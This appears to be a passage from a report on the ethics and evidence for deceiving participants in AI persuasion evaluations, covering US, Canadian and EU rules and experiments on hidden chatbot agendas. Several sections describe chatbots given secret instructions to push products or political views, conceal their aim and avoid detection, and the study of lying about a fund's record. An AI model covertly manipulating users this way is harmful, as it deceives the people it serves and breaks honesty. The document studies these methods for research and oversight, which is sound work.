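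IRBs must also find that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under the regulations, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as research risks. If the developer learns which appeals sell the fund best and uses them in its commercial product, future customers may lose money, but the board should not count those losses as a risk of the study. The regulations therefore leave out one of the more serious objections to persuasion research by companies.

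### The exemption for benign interventions

Some studies can avoid most of these requirements through an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions." The participants must be adults who agree beforehand. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. One example in the regulations is having participants decide how to divide a small amount of cash with someone else, which is fairly close to having them divide $20 between a savings account and a fund.

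When researchers deceive participants about the "nature or purposes" of the research, they can use the exemption only if participants agree to take part after learning that they will be unaware of these or misled about them. The researchers do not have to disclose what the deception is.

In 2017, the federal advisory committee on research protections considered whether some example studies would be exempt, and the US health department published the examples (HHS, 2017). In one, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey after their meal, and researchers secretly assign them to see a suggested service charge or none. The researchers tell them beforehand that some aspects of the study will be revealed only at the end. The committee judged this study exempt. In another, students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team eventually rejects them. They also know the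 researchers are withholding something, but the committee judged that many would feel shame and humiliation, so the study was not exempt.

The unannounced "usability test" does not qualify. The same test, with the same chatbot and instructions, probably would if the developer added a one-sentence warning to the consent form like the one in the restaurant study. Um would still consider that warning too vague to count as permission.

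The dating example shows that such a warning does not always secure the exemption. If the chatbot is told to make savers feel guilty about neglecting their families, the developer has reason to expect that some will find the conversation offensive. A long test would also be ineligible, because the committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. The exemption would therefore not cover a chatbot that befriends people over a month. It could cover a ten-minute conversation with a follow-up survey a month later, because the time limit applies to the intervention and not to data collection.

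It is unclear whether the exemption covers content deception. The developer might tell participants that the assistant will try to sell them the fund, then have it lie about the fund's record. Those participants know the purpose of the research, so one could argue that the condition about deception does not apply. A board could reasonably reply that false advice is part of the study's "nature." Either way, the board would have to consider whether the lie is harmless and whether participants might act on it later.

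### A comparison with Canada

Canadian universities follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2), which shares many principles and procedures with the APA code, according to Lumen Learning. Its conditions for altering consent look much like the American ones. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the alteration must be unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and answering the research question with ordinary consent must be impossible or impracticable, not merely inconvenient.

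The Canadian and US rules differ mainly in what they require after the study. Canadian researchers who alter consent must debrief participants and let them refuse consent and withdraw their data, whenever this is possible, practicable and appropriate. The Common Rule requires researchers only to give participants additional information. A saver in Toronto who resents the sales pitch can therefore usually withdraw her data, while one in Ohio can do so only if the university's policy or the researcher's professional code allows it, as Oregon State's policy and APA Standard 8.07 both do.

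The table shows how the rules apply to three versions of the investment study. In the version with a false claim, participants know that the assistant will promote the fund, but not that it will lie about the fund's record.

| Rule | "Usability test" that hides the sales goal | Warning that the assistant may favor one option | Known sales goal, but a false claim about the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
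| APA standard 8.07 | Allowed if the value is significant and no honest method would work | Does not apply, because the warning removes the deception | Same conditions as for the hidden goal |
| Common Rule, altered consent | Doubtful, because a reasonable person would probably want to know the goal | Probably allowed | Doubtful if people would want to know that the assistant may lie |
| Common Rule, benign intervention | Not exempt | Exempt if the conversation is harmless and the form mentions withheld details | Arguable, and only if the claim is harmless |
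| Oregon State policy | Not allowed if the goal would put people off | Probably allowed | Not allowed if the lying would put people off |
| TCPS 2 | Allowed if ordinary consent is impracticable, with a chance to withdraw data | Probably allowed | Same as for the hidden goal, if the claim is unlikely to harm welfare |

### When the rules do not reach a company

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It normally doesn't apply to a developer that funds the savings study itself and runs it with its own staff. The agencies' main sanction is to stop funding a project, which has no effect on a company that receives no federal funds. In 2012, for example, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users without telling them, to see whether emotional posts affected what they wrote. The journal that published the results later acknowledged that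 Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

Calling a federally funded study an evaluation does not take it outside the rule. The definition of research in the eCFR text includes "testing, and evaluation" designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A published study of how well chatbots sell funds would meet this definition, but a private check before a release might not. The definition also excludes authorized operational activities that support national security missions, and a government agency could conceivably classify a test of AI propaganda as such an activity.

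The Common Rule leaves state laws in place, and these can fill part of the gap. Maryland, for instance, requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds the work.

The APA code binds the association's members, and other psychologists where a licensing board or university adopts it. A member who works for the developer must therefore follow 8.07. The code does not cover the developer's computer scientists, and the draft revision would not change that, though it would hold psychologists who work outside institutions to standards comparable to those of IRB-approved studies. Even a university committee may lack authority over a study. The Zurich committee's advice on the Reddit experiment, for example, did not bind the researchers.

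Some companies have set up their own committees to review studies with participants, such as Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. A company can also pay an independent IRB to review its plans. But a company that arranges review voluntarily can choose who sits on the board and what powers it has. Under the Common Rule, an IRB needs at least five members, including someone with no other connection to the institution and someone whose main concerns are not scientific. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. A developer could adopt all of these rules now. The ban on conflicting interests would matter most, because a reviewer with stock options gains if the savings assistant reaches the market on time.

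*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) describes other ways in which companies differ from universities. For example, companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements before using an unreleased model. Even if an agreement allows participants to report harm, its legal language may deter them. A saver who felt manipulated might then not complain, and the company would have no record of the problem.

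McKee also estimated how often AI papers reported basic protections. He used a language model to find the papers at two large conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023), that had collected original data from people. Of these papers, 25.8 percent reported independent ethics review, 17.5 percent reported consent and 24.6 percent reported paying participants. At NeurIPS, 53.6 percent reported ethics review and 43.8 percent reported consent, compared with 9.9 percent and 2.6 percent at AAAI. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 with questions about ethics approval and pay, which may explain part of the gap.

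These figures measure reporting, so some of the researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it. Many of the studies probably involved no more risk than labeling pictures. The figures also predate most persuasion evaluations of chatbots and would be a poor estimate of what a large laboratory does in 2026. But they do show that AI researchers came to these evaluations without the research ethics habits psychologists had acquired since Milgram.

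Recruitment platforms can use contracts to impose conditions on researchers who aren't covered by any regulation. Prolific, for example, lets researchers screen for people who have said they accept deception, but this filter protects participants only when researchers choose to use it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than research on people, so it can apply to a company however it is funded. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

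Lawmakers amended the act shortly before that date through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 but left Article 50 largely unchanged, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes one deferral, which gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this deferral did not extend to systems that interact with people. Both duties now apply.

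Article 50 requires a developer to disclose that its chatbot is an AI, but it does not require anyone to disclose the chatbot's goal. A developer that openly presents its savings assistant as a chatbot therefore complies, even if it keeps the instruction to recommend the fund secret. Presenting the chatbot as "Sam, one of our advisers" would breach the duty, unless one of the act's research exemptions applies.

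The act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The second exemption probably covers "Sam" if the developer tests an unreleased model on paid volunteers, in a study interface with an invented fund, because that setting is much closer to a laboratory than to a bank. It does not cover testing the same model on customers of a live banking app.

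The law is less clear for a model that is already on sale, as many are when outside researchers study them. A university that builds "Sam" on top of a commercial model can argue that it made that system only for research. The developer has a weaker argument if it only gives its existing product a human name temporarily. The act's preamble states that AI systems not made only for research remain subject to the act when people use them for research, so a scientific purpose is not enough by itself to exempt them.

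Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers using a system as well as selling it. A test with a $20 bonus falls far short of the significant harm that the ban requires, but persuading a bank's customers to move their retirement savings might reach it, even as part of an experiment.

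### California's bot law

California passed a narrower disclosure law in 2018. As enacted, it forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

The law has no exemption for research, but most evaluations fall outside it because nobody is selling anything. If "Sam" persuades volunteers to put a bonus into an invented fund, they are not buying anything. Customers who put money into a real fund through a live banking app would be making a purchase, and the developer could be liable if it also meant to deceive them about what they were buying. Political studies carry more risk. Suppose researchers have a bot pose as a human and give Californians false arguments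 about a ballot measure a week before the vote. Even if the researchers only wanted to measure persuasion, they would struggle to deny that the bot was there to influence votes.

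## Does deception make an evaluation's results more valid?

The APA code and the Common Rule allow researchers to deceive participants only when an honest study would not work. A developer that hides its savings assistant's sales goal therefore has to believe an honest study would give the wrong answer.

There is a decent case that deception makes the results more valid. Suppose the developer tells 300 savers that the assistant has instructions to sell them the technology fund. Some will leave everything in the savings account to prove that no chatbot can fool them. Others will guess that the researchers are hoping for a big effect and follow the assistant's advice to help them. A few will invest more cautiously than usual because someone is watching. The developer would learn little from these people about customers who had no reason to doubt the assistant. A company that wanted to manipulate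 its customers would not warn them, so a test that warns participants leaves out much of what makes the danger serious.

This argument treats two effects of telling participants the truth as one. Participants who know what the researchers expect may change their answers without changing their minds, which makes the measurement wrong. Telling participants that the chatbot is selling something may also make them judge its claims more critically, but then the measurement is right, because the chatbot really does persuade them less. Researchers have studied both effects and found very different results.

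### Demand effects

Demand effects are changes in behavior that occur because participants guess what the researchers want. The idea comes from the psychologist Martin Orne. According to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, he was struck by how helpful participants were, because they believed in science and tried to advance it by playing the "good subject." In the savings study, a good subject might move a few dollars into the fund to help the researchers.

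Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish demand effects from two related problems. People may behave differently because someone is observing them, and they may give answers that make them look good, whatever the researchers expect. A false cover story can reduce demand effects and perhaps the wish to look good, but it doesn't stop people from reacting to being observed. Anyone who has signed a consent form for a "usability test" still knows that a researcher may read the transcript, and only a covert field experiment removes that knowledge.

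*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* estimated the size of demand effects by pooling 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, so if savers' final splits had a standard deviation of $5, this effect would be about $1. The effects varied so much that, in a new study, the cues could plausibly move responses by as much as 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis or 0.46 away from it.

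Much of this research involved students in laboratories, whereas AI evaluators mostly recruit online. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested 2,252 people on Prolific. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger, and the researchers told some participants that they expected people to give more than usual. Afterwards, 57 percent of the participants who were told this thought the hypothesis was about giving a large share, compared with 14 percent of those who were not. But those who were told gave 35 cents on average and the others gave 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two experiments, which used a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group, also found no detectable demand effect. Woodley and colleagues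 conclude that demand effects in studies like these are typically smaller than 0.20 standard deviations.

Mummolo and Peterson had already reached a similar result with more than 12,000 people. They repeated five well-known political experiments and told some participants what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to respond as expected did not consistently change them. Mummolo and Peterson suggest that deceiving participants about a study's aim may often be unnecessary.

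Demand effects of this size are also small compared with how much chatbots can persuade people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. After three rounds, their agreement with the misconception had fallen by 0.84 standard deviations. A demand effect of 0.20 would account for less than a quarter of that. But it could account for all of a subtle effect, so a developer testing for subtle influence should worry about it more.

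Two exceptions matter for AI evaluations. Woodley and colleagues describe experiments by de Quidt and colleagues in which researchers told participants that acting in a certain way would do the researchers a favor. This shifted behavior by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by not asking for favors. Woodley and colleagues also describe a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to their games. People who use chatbots every day, or who detest them, might likewise want to defend or discredit them in a study that is openly about AI manipulation.

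Knowing the aim doesn't always spoil a study of political attitudes, either. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers told all participants that they might have to follow certain social media creators, and 73 percent listed the creators' effect on political attitudes as a motive for the study. One group followed creators whose content they did not perceive as political, and their policy preferences still moved to the left, so they were probably not trying to please the researchers.

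### False purposes and suspicion

Most economists, by contrast, do not allow deception in experiments. They fear that participants who suspect a trick will stop behaving naturally, both in that study and in later ones, which would make the data less valid.

Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, tested this in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. In the first, 927 participants flipped a coin ten times in private and earned five cents for every winning flip they reported. The researchers told some of them truthfully that the study was about honesty and gave others a vague or false description. In the second, 1,209 participants rolled a die for up to 50 cents, and one group read that the research was about "Juggling Clowns," a story absurd enough to make people suspect a lie.

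Honest reporting would have earned participants an average of 25 cents in both studies. They claimed about 29 cents for the coins and 35 for the die, so some of them cheated, but the stated purpose had no robust effect on how much they cheated. People given the clown story were more suspicious but cheated no more or less than the others. In the coin study, 17 percent of participants suspected some deception, but only 4 percent suspected that the stated purpose was false. Suspicious participants were slightly more likely to report winning flips, but suspicion was unrelated to payoffs in the die study.

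Only 11 percent of participants in the second study said they had never experienced deception in research. Those who had experienced it were more suspicious and paid closer attention, but their reports were no less honest. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who recruit from the same participant pool as psychologists. However, 31 percent of the people without such experience said they had lost trust in researchers after deception, or expected to. Rahwan and colleagues still recommend deception only as a last resort.

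The result is evidence against the economists' fear and equally against the need for a cover story. False purposes neither damaged the data nor improved it over telling the truth, even though people have an obvious reason to look good in a study of honesty. Evaluators can't simply assume the same holds for persuasion, because a saver who learns that her adviser has a sales goal has a good reason to discount its advice, whereas learning that a study is about honesty doesn't make cheating less profitable.

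### Does it matter who people think they are talking to?

A developer that wants to know how persuasive a chatbot's arguments are might use identity deception, presenting them as a human's, because people may distrust machines or trust them too much.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert." Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels.

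Not everyone believed the label. In the "expert" group, 21 percent wrote that they suspected an AI, 45 percent described a human, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues left out those who had detected the AI. More people also quit in the expert condition, 47.5 percent against 42.7 percent, so the deception may have led some participants to drop out without changing the study's finding.

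*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory more when participants thought it was human. The participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had agreed to take part in deceptive studies. They discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with the chatbot, which some believed was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points in this group and by 7 among people who knew they were talking to an AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

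The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and had no corresponding reason to exclude skeptics from the AI group. Roughly 180 people remained in the human-label group. If the 87 had stayed in and their beliefs had not changed, the group's average drop would have been about 9 points, not much more than the AI group's 7. That assumption is pessimistic, and the excluded people resembled the others in age, education and prior belief. But people who see through a false identity may well be harder to persuade in general, and a study that excludes them measures the effect on the more trusting participants.

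Health may also be a special case, as Ballot and colleagues suggest, because people seem warier of machines on medical matters. An AI label matters very little when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30 percent of those without a label remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labeling written persuasive messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

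A developer can therefore tell participants that the savings assistant is an AI and expect roughly the same result. It needs to present the assistant as "Sam, one of our advisers" only if it wants to know how believing Sam is human affects participants. Even then, it could hire human advisers for comparison, although their advice would differ from the chatbot's in other ways.

### What a warning does to persuasion

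Hiding the chatbot's goal, however, can change the results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot was identical across groups, and the server received no information about which group a participant was in. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in the third group, about half as much as in the other two. These participants also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. All three groups had the impression that a campaign promoting the policy was contacting them, so naming an interested party had not been enough to produce this resistance.

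Much less information can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short general warning before a political conversation that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade people, and that a model may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings cut the change in beliefs by 48 percent. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the model would argue had no significant further effect. The estimates for both warnings had wide margins of error, so this comparison is not very precise.

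The true reduction may be greater than half. Orchinik and Rand had the chatbot argue against people's initial beliefs, unless those beliefs were near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, whether or not anyone argues with them. If 2 of the 8.4 points of change in the unwarned group would have happened anyway, a cut of 4 points removes nearly two-thirds of the actual persuasion.

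Telling people that a chatbot is biased toward the party they oppose also weakens persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favored that party. The strongest version of the warning added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the party. It reduced belief change by 28 percent. These participants also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. A demand effect would hardly require that much effort, so the warning probably changed how they dealt with the arguments and not merely what they reported at the end.

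Shopping may be different. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book that they could keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When a chatbot secretly promoted these books, 61.2 percent of participants chose one. When the researchers warned participants and marked the books as "Sponsored," 55.5 percent did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

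The margins of error are consistent with a drop of about 12 points, so the warning may have had some effect. It could also reasonably matter less here, because a reader can accept that somebody paid to promote a thriller and still want to read it. She has no opinion to defend, and a bad choice would do her little harm. The savings study is an intermediate case, since it involves a commercial recommendation but the adviser's honesty matters a great deal to the decision.

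### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All of these experiments had people talk to a chatbot about a chosen subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot with a hidden agenda could persuade people who used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, partly for paid tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and trust it.

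In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. When a conversation touched on a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to slip in a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, it was not to bring up basic income. Another 1,106 participants used the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly and at length against their view.

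All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topic. They knew they were in a study, and the consent form mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information, so this was not strictly a covert field experiment.

After eight weeks, the hidden instruction had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1 point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

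The two groups differed in much more than secrecy, so these results don't show that secret persuasion is a tenth as powerful as open persuasion. The chatbot with the hidden instruction mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. When it did mention basic income, the sentences naming it had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Very roughly, an average participant in the hidden group read 120 words about basic income over two months. People in the open group read more than that in one sitting and answered the survey immediately afterwards.

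Velez and colleagues tried to correct for some of this. They estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among participants who received an argument for the assigned side. The corresponding estimate was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey. That analysis was not planned in advance, and these people were not a random subset. Still, exposure and recency seem to explain part of the gap, and brief asides are presumably less convincing than a sustained argument. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap is due to secrecy.

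The word "overt" can also mislead, because it refers to how openly the chatbot argued, not to whether its instructions were disclosed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came much closer to isolating secrecy. They kept the chatbot the same, varied what people knew about it, and found that keeping the instructions secret roughly doubled the effect. Salvi and colleagues changed the chatbot's behavior instead. When they told it to conceal its intent, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. These results suggest that people are easier to persuade when they don't know the chatbot's aim, but that the chatbot has to hold back to keep them from noticing it.

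A hidden instruction can influence participants' attitudes when the conversation covers its subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had largely disappeared nine weeks after the instructions ended.

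The hidden design revealed two things that an announced test of persuasion about basic income would have missed. One was how rarely the chatbot had an opportunity to argue its position. The researchers had chosen an issue that could come up naturally in many conversations, and they expected nearly everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested questions to the service to create more opportunities. Basic income had come up much more often in simulations. When the researchers replayed 100 opening messages from earlier conversations, the chatbot mentioned it in 30 percent of cases when arguing for it and 23 percent when arguing against it. The difference may be because those earlier conversations included paid tasks such as researching economic data.

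The researchers also tested whether participants noticed the instruction. Participants who used the modified chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased and that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations in each case. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If the researchers had told participants about the instruction, they could not have tested whether anyone would notice it, and many participants would probably have brought up basic income or avoided the subject.

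The experiment is a limited guide to what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues studied only one issue and told the chatbot to be restrained. They also changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

### Which questions need deception

The table applies this evidence to questions that the developer of the savings assistant might ask.

| Question | What the developer needs to hide |
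| --- | --- |
| How persuasive is a chatbot that people know is an AI? | Nothing about its identity |
| How much does it matter if people think the adviser is human? | The chatbot's identity, unless it hires human advisers for comparison |
| How far can the assistant move savers who know it may be biased? | Nothing beyond which option it favors, and probably not even that |
| How far can it move savers who suspect nothing? | That it has a sales goal |
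| Would savers notice the sales goal? | That it has a sales goal |
| How often would it get the chance to sell the fund in ordinary use? | Which product it promotes, and when |

A developer who wants to know whether savers would notice the sales goal has to conceal it, since savers can't discover what they have already been told. Whether concealment is also needed to measure the effect on unsuspecting savers is an empirical question. The political experiments suggest that the effect measured in a warned group would be about half the true one.

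An estimate that is predictably too low can still be useful. If warned savers move $4 toward the fund, that is already evidence that the assistant is dangerously persuasive, and the developer does not need to deceive anyone to find out whether the true figure is $6 or $8. The unwarned test becomes necessary only when the warned result is so small that the decision to release the model depends on how much the warning reduced the effect.

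A developer that tests many models could also measure this suppression once, with a modest unwarned group, and adjust later results. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across topics, which gives this idea some support. But reductions ranged from about half in their experiments to 28 percent in DiGiuseppe and Robison's, and possibly much less for books, so the developer would need a figure for its own task and wording. It would also need to check that figure on new models, because a warning might have less effect on a model that sells by quietly leaving things out than on one that pushes hard, and the developer should worry more about the first kind.

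If a warning halves the effect, the developer needs about four times as many participants to measure it with the same relative precision. That costs more money, but the participants will at least have known that the assistant might be trying to influence them.

The case for reaching people in ordinary use is limited, because a developer can already count how often customers raise a subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when elections and voting made up about 0.51 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude. Such counts show how many chances a chatbot has to persuade people, but not how well it would use them. To measure that, Velez and colleagues had to test the modified chatbot on real people, but they did not have to hide the study's existence.

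None of these experiments tested whether researchers need to plant false information, such as a lie about a fund's record, to learn whether a chatbot can sell the fund. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT not to fabricate evidence or deceive anyone, and it still changed many people's minds. A developer therefore has little reason to add false claims when measuring persuasion in general, but it has to show savers a false claim to find out whether they would catch it.

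## How much harm does research deception do?

A developer that hides its savings assistant's sales goal should know how much harm the deception will do. Participants may feel foolish or upset when they learn the truth, or trust people less afterwards. The deception may also harm other researchers, who recruit the same people for honest studies and may find that they no longer believe the instructions. Psychologists and economists have been measuring both kinds of harm since the 1960s, mostly with lies that were smaller and briefer than those in many AI evaluations.

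### Mood, self-esteem and trust

Epley and Huff (1998) repeated an earlier experiment that involved deception and told only half of their participants about the deception straight away. Participants reported little harm from the deception, but significant harm from the negative feedback that some of them received. Those who learned of the deception became more suspicious than those who did not, and the difference lasted for three months.

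In *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013) compared false instructions about a task, false feedback, and an experimenter who behaved unprofessionally. Neither the false instructions nor the false feedback hurt participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers, but the experimenter's unprofessional behavior did.

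These two experiments' findings on feedback seem to conflict, possibly because false feedback can be neutral or flattering, while criticism tends to hurt whether or not it is true. In both experiments, how researchers treated people mattered more than whether they lied. A hidden sales goal would therefore probably upset few savers, but making them feel guilty about neglecting their families could upset many more, even if researchers had disclosed this in the consent form.

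Online workers seem to see it much the same way. In a survey by Rahwan and colleagues, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk worried most about false feedback about themselves and hidden measurements such as filming. They worried least about researchers giving a false purpose for a study or presenting two related studies as unrelated. Seventy-eight percent said researchers should be allowed to give false purposes. But when the researchers paid them to guess correctly what other workers thought, they estimated that only 54 percent would agree. Either they misjudged their peers or some of them were more tolerant in their answers than in private.

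Older surveys conflict on whether participants mind being deceived. Hertwig and Ortmann, who reviewed them in *Deception in Experiments*, found plenty of support for the view that they don't, including Milgram's questionnaire. In some studies, participants in deceptive experiments reported more enjoyment, less boredom and more educational benefit than participants in honest ones. Deception may have little to do with the difference, though, since a staged emergency is more interesting than filling in a questionnaire.

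Other studies in the same review found the opposite. In an experiment by Allen (1983), only the deceived participants called the study worthless, were annoyed by it and would not recommend it to a friend. Oliansky (1991) reported severe negative emotions in some people who wrongly believed that they controlled another participant. Finney repeated a well-known conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. The deceived participants were more depressed, hostile and anxious than the others. They did not avoid later research or doubt its scientific value, so a researcher who measured only willingness to return would have missed these effects.

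### What a reassuring average can miss

The experiments tested mild deceptions, partly because of ethics review. Review boards were once rare but came to examine deceptive research rigorously, according to an article in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. A board will refuse a study it expects to cause serious distress, so hardly anyone can now test how much a cruel deception hurts. The reassuring results therefore apply to lies that a committee already considered fairly harmless, and are no evidence about the harm from Milgram's experiment or from a chatbot that befriends someone for a month.

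Many of the older surveys also questioned college students. According to Hertwig and Ortmann, students were less critical of deceptive research than psychologists, faculty and ethics committee members were. Students may also expect to be deceived. In negotiation research, people who expected lies did not necessarily react badly to them. A student may therefore be untroubled by a false cover story because he expected one, while a retired saver who thinks she is helping to improve an app may not expect it.

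Asking participants whether they minded can also understate the harm. Researchers usually ask, as Milgram did, after explaining why the deception was necessary. The participant has already given up an hour, and the person asking is often the one who told the lie. Saying "I minded" means admitting to having been fooled and criticizing someone who has just apologized. The woman whose account Baumrind published felt ashamed and told nobody for eight years, so she would very likely have said she was satisfied in a survey at the end of the session.

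Averages also hide rare harm. Suppose that a deception seriously upsets one person in a hundred. An experiment with 100 participants would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no such person, and one distressed participant would hardly change the average mood. An evaluation that used the same deception on 3,000 people would seriously upset about 30 of them.

The evidence suggests that a brief, mild lie does little measurable harm to most people who discover it, and it doesn't show that deception usually does lasting damage. This finding is relevant to a ten-minute chat involving a $20 bonus, but it can't be generalized to every study that an ethics board would classify as deception.

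### Why economists refuse to deceive

Experimental economists object to deception mainly because it harms other people's research. They pay participants according to their choices, and this works only if participants believe the instructions. Someone who suspects that the other player is a computer, or that everyone will get the same payment, is playing a different game from the one the researcher designed.

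Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, describe participants' belief in instructions as a public good. Every researcher who uses the laboratory benefits from it, and any of them can use it up. A researcher who lies to participants gets a publication but leaves later researchers with suspicious participants. Economists therefore enforce a norm against false statements, though they generally allow researchers to leave out information. Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, notes that some economics journals reject deceptive studies without sending them for review.

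Hertwig and Ortmann describe an incident that illustrates the fear. During a mock jury study by MacCoun and Kerr (1987), one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Researchers had faked a seizure in a classic psychology experiment to see whether bystanders would help. Three of the other five jurors said afterwards that they had doubted the seizure was real, and two looked for hidden observers while they helped. The only juror who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course.

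Jamison and colleagues tested the economists' claim by deceiving people and inviting them back. In the first round, 261 people at the University of California, Berkeley, most of them undergraduates, played a game in which one player sends money to another, the researchers triple it, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers told everyone that their partner was human, but 129 of them were paired with a computer. They revealed this while participants waited for their checks. Two or three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study, with an extra $10 for coming.

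In the second round, participants divided $20 between themselves and a stranger, chose between safer and riskier gambles, and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

| Outcome in the second round | Deceived in the first round | Not deceived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Came back, everyone | 51% | 58% |
| Came back, women | 43% | 66% |
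| Came back, men | 65% | 48% |
| Average amount kept out of $20 | $14.92 | $14.58 |
| Betrayed their partner in the prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 65% |
| Made inconsistent choices between gambles | 14% | 3% |

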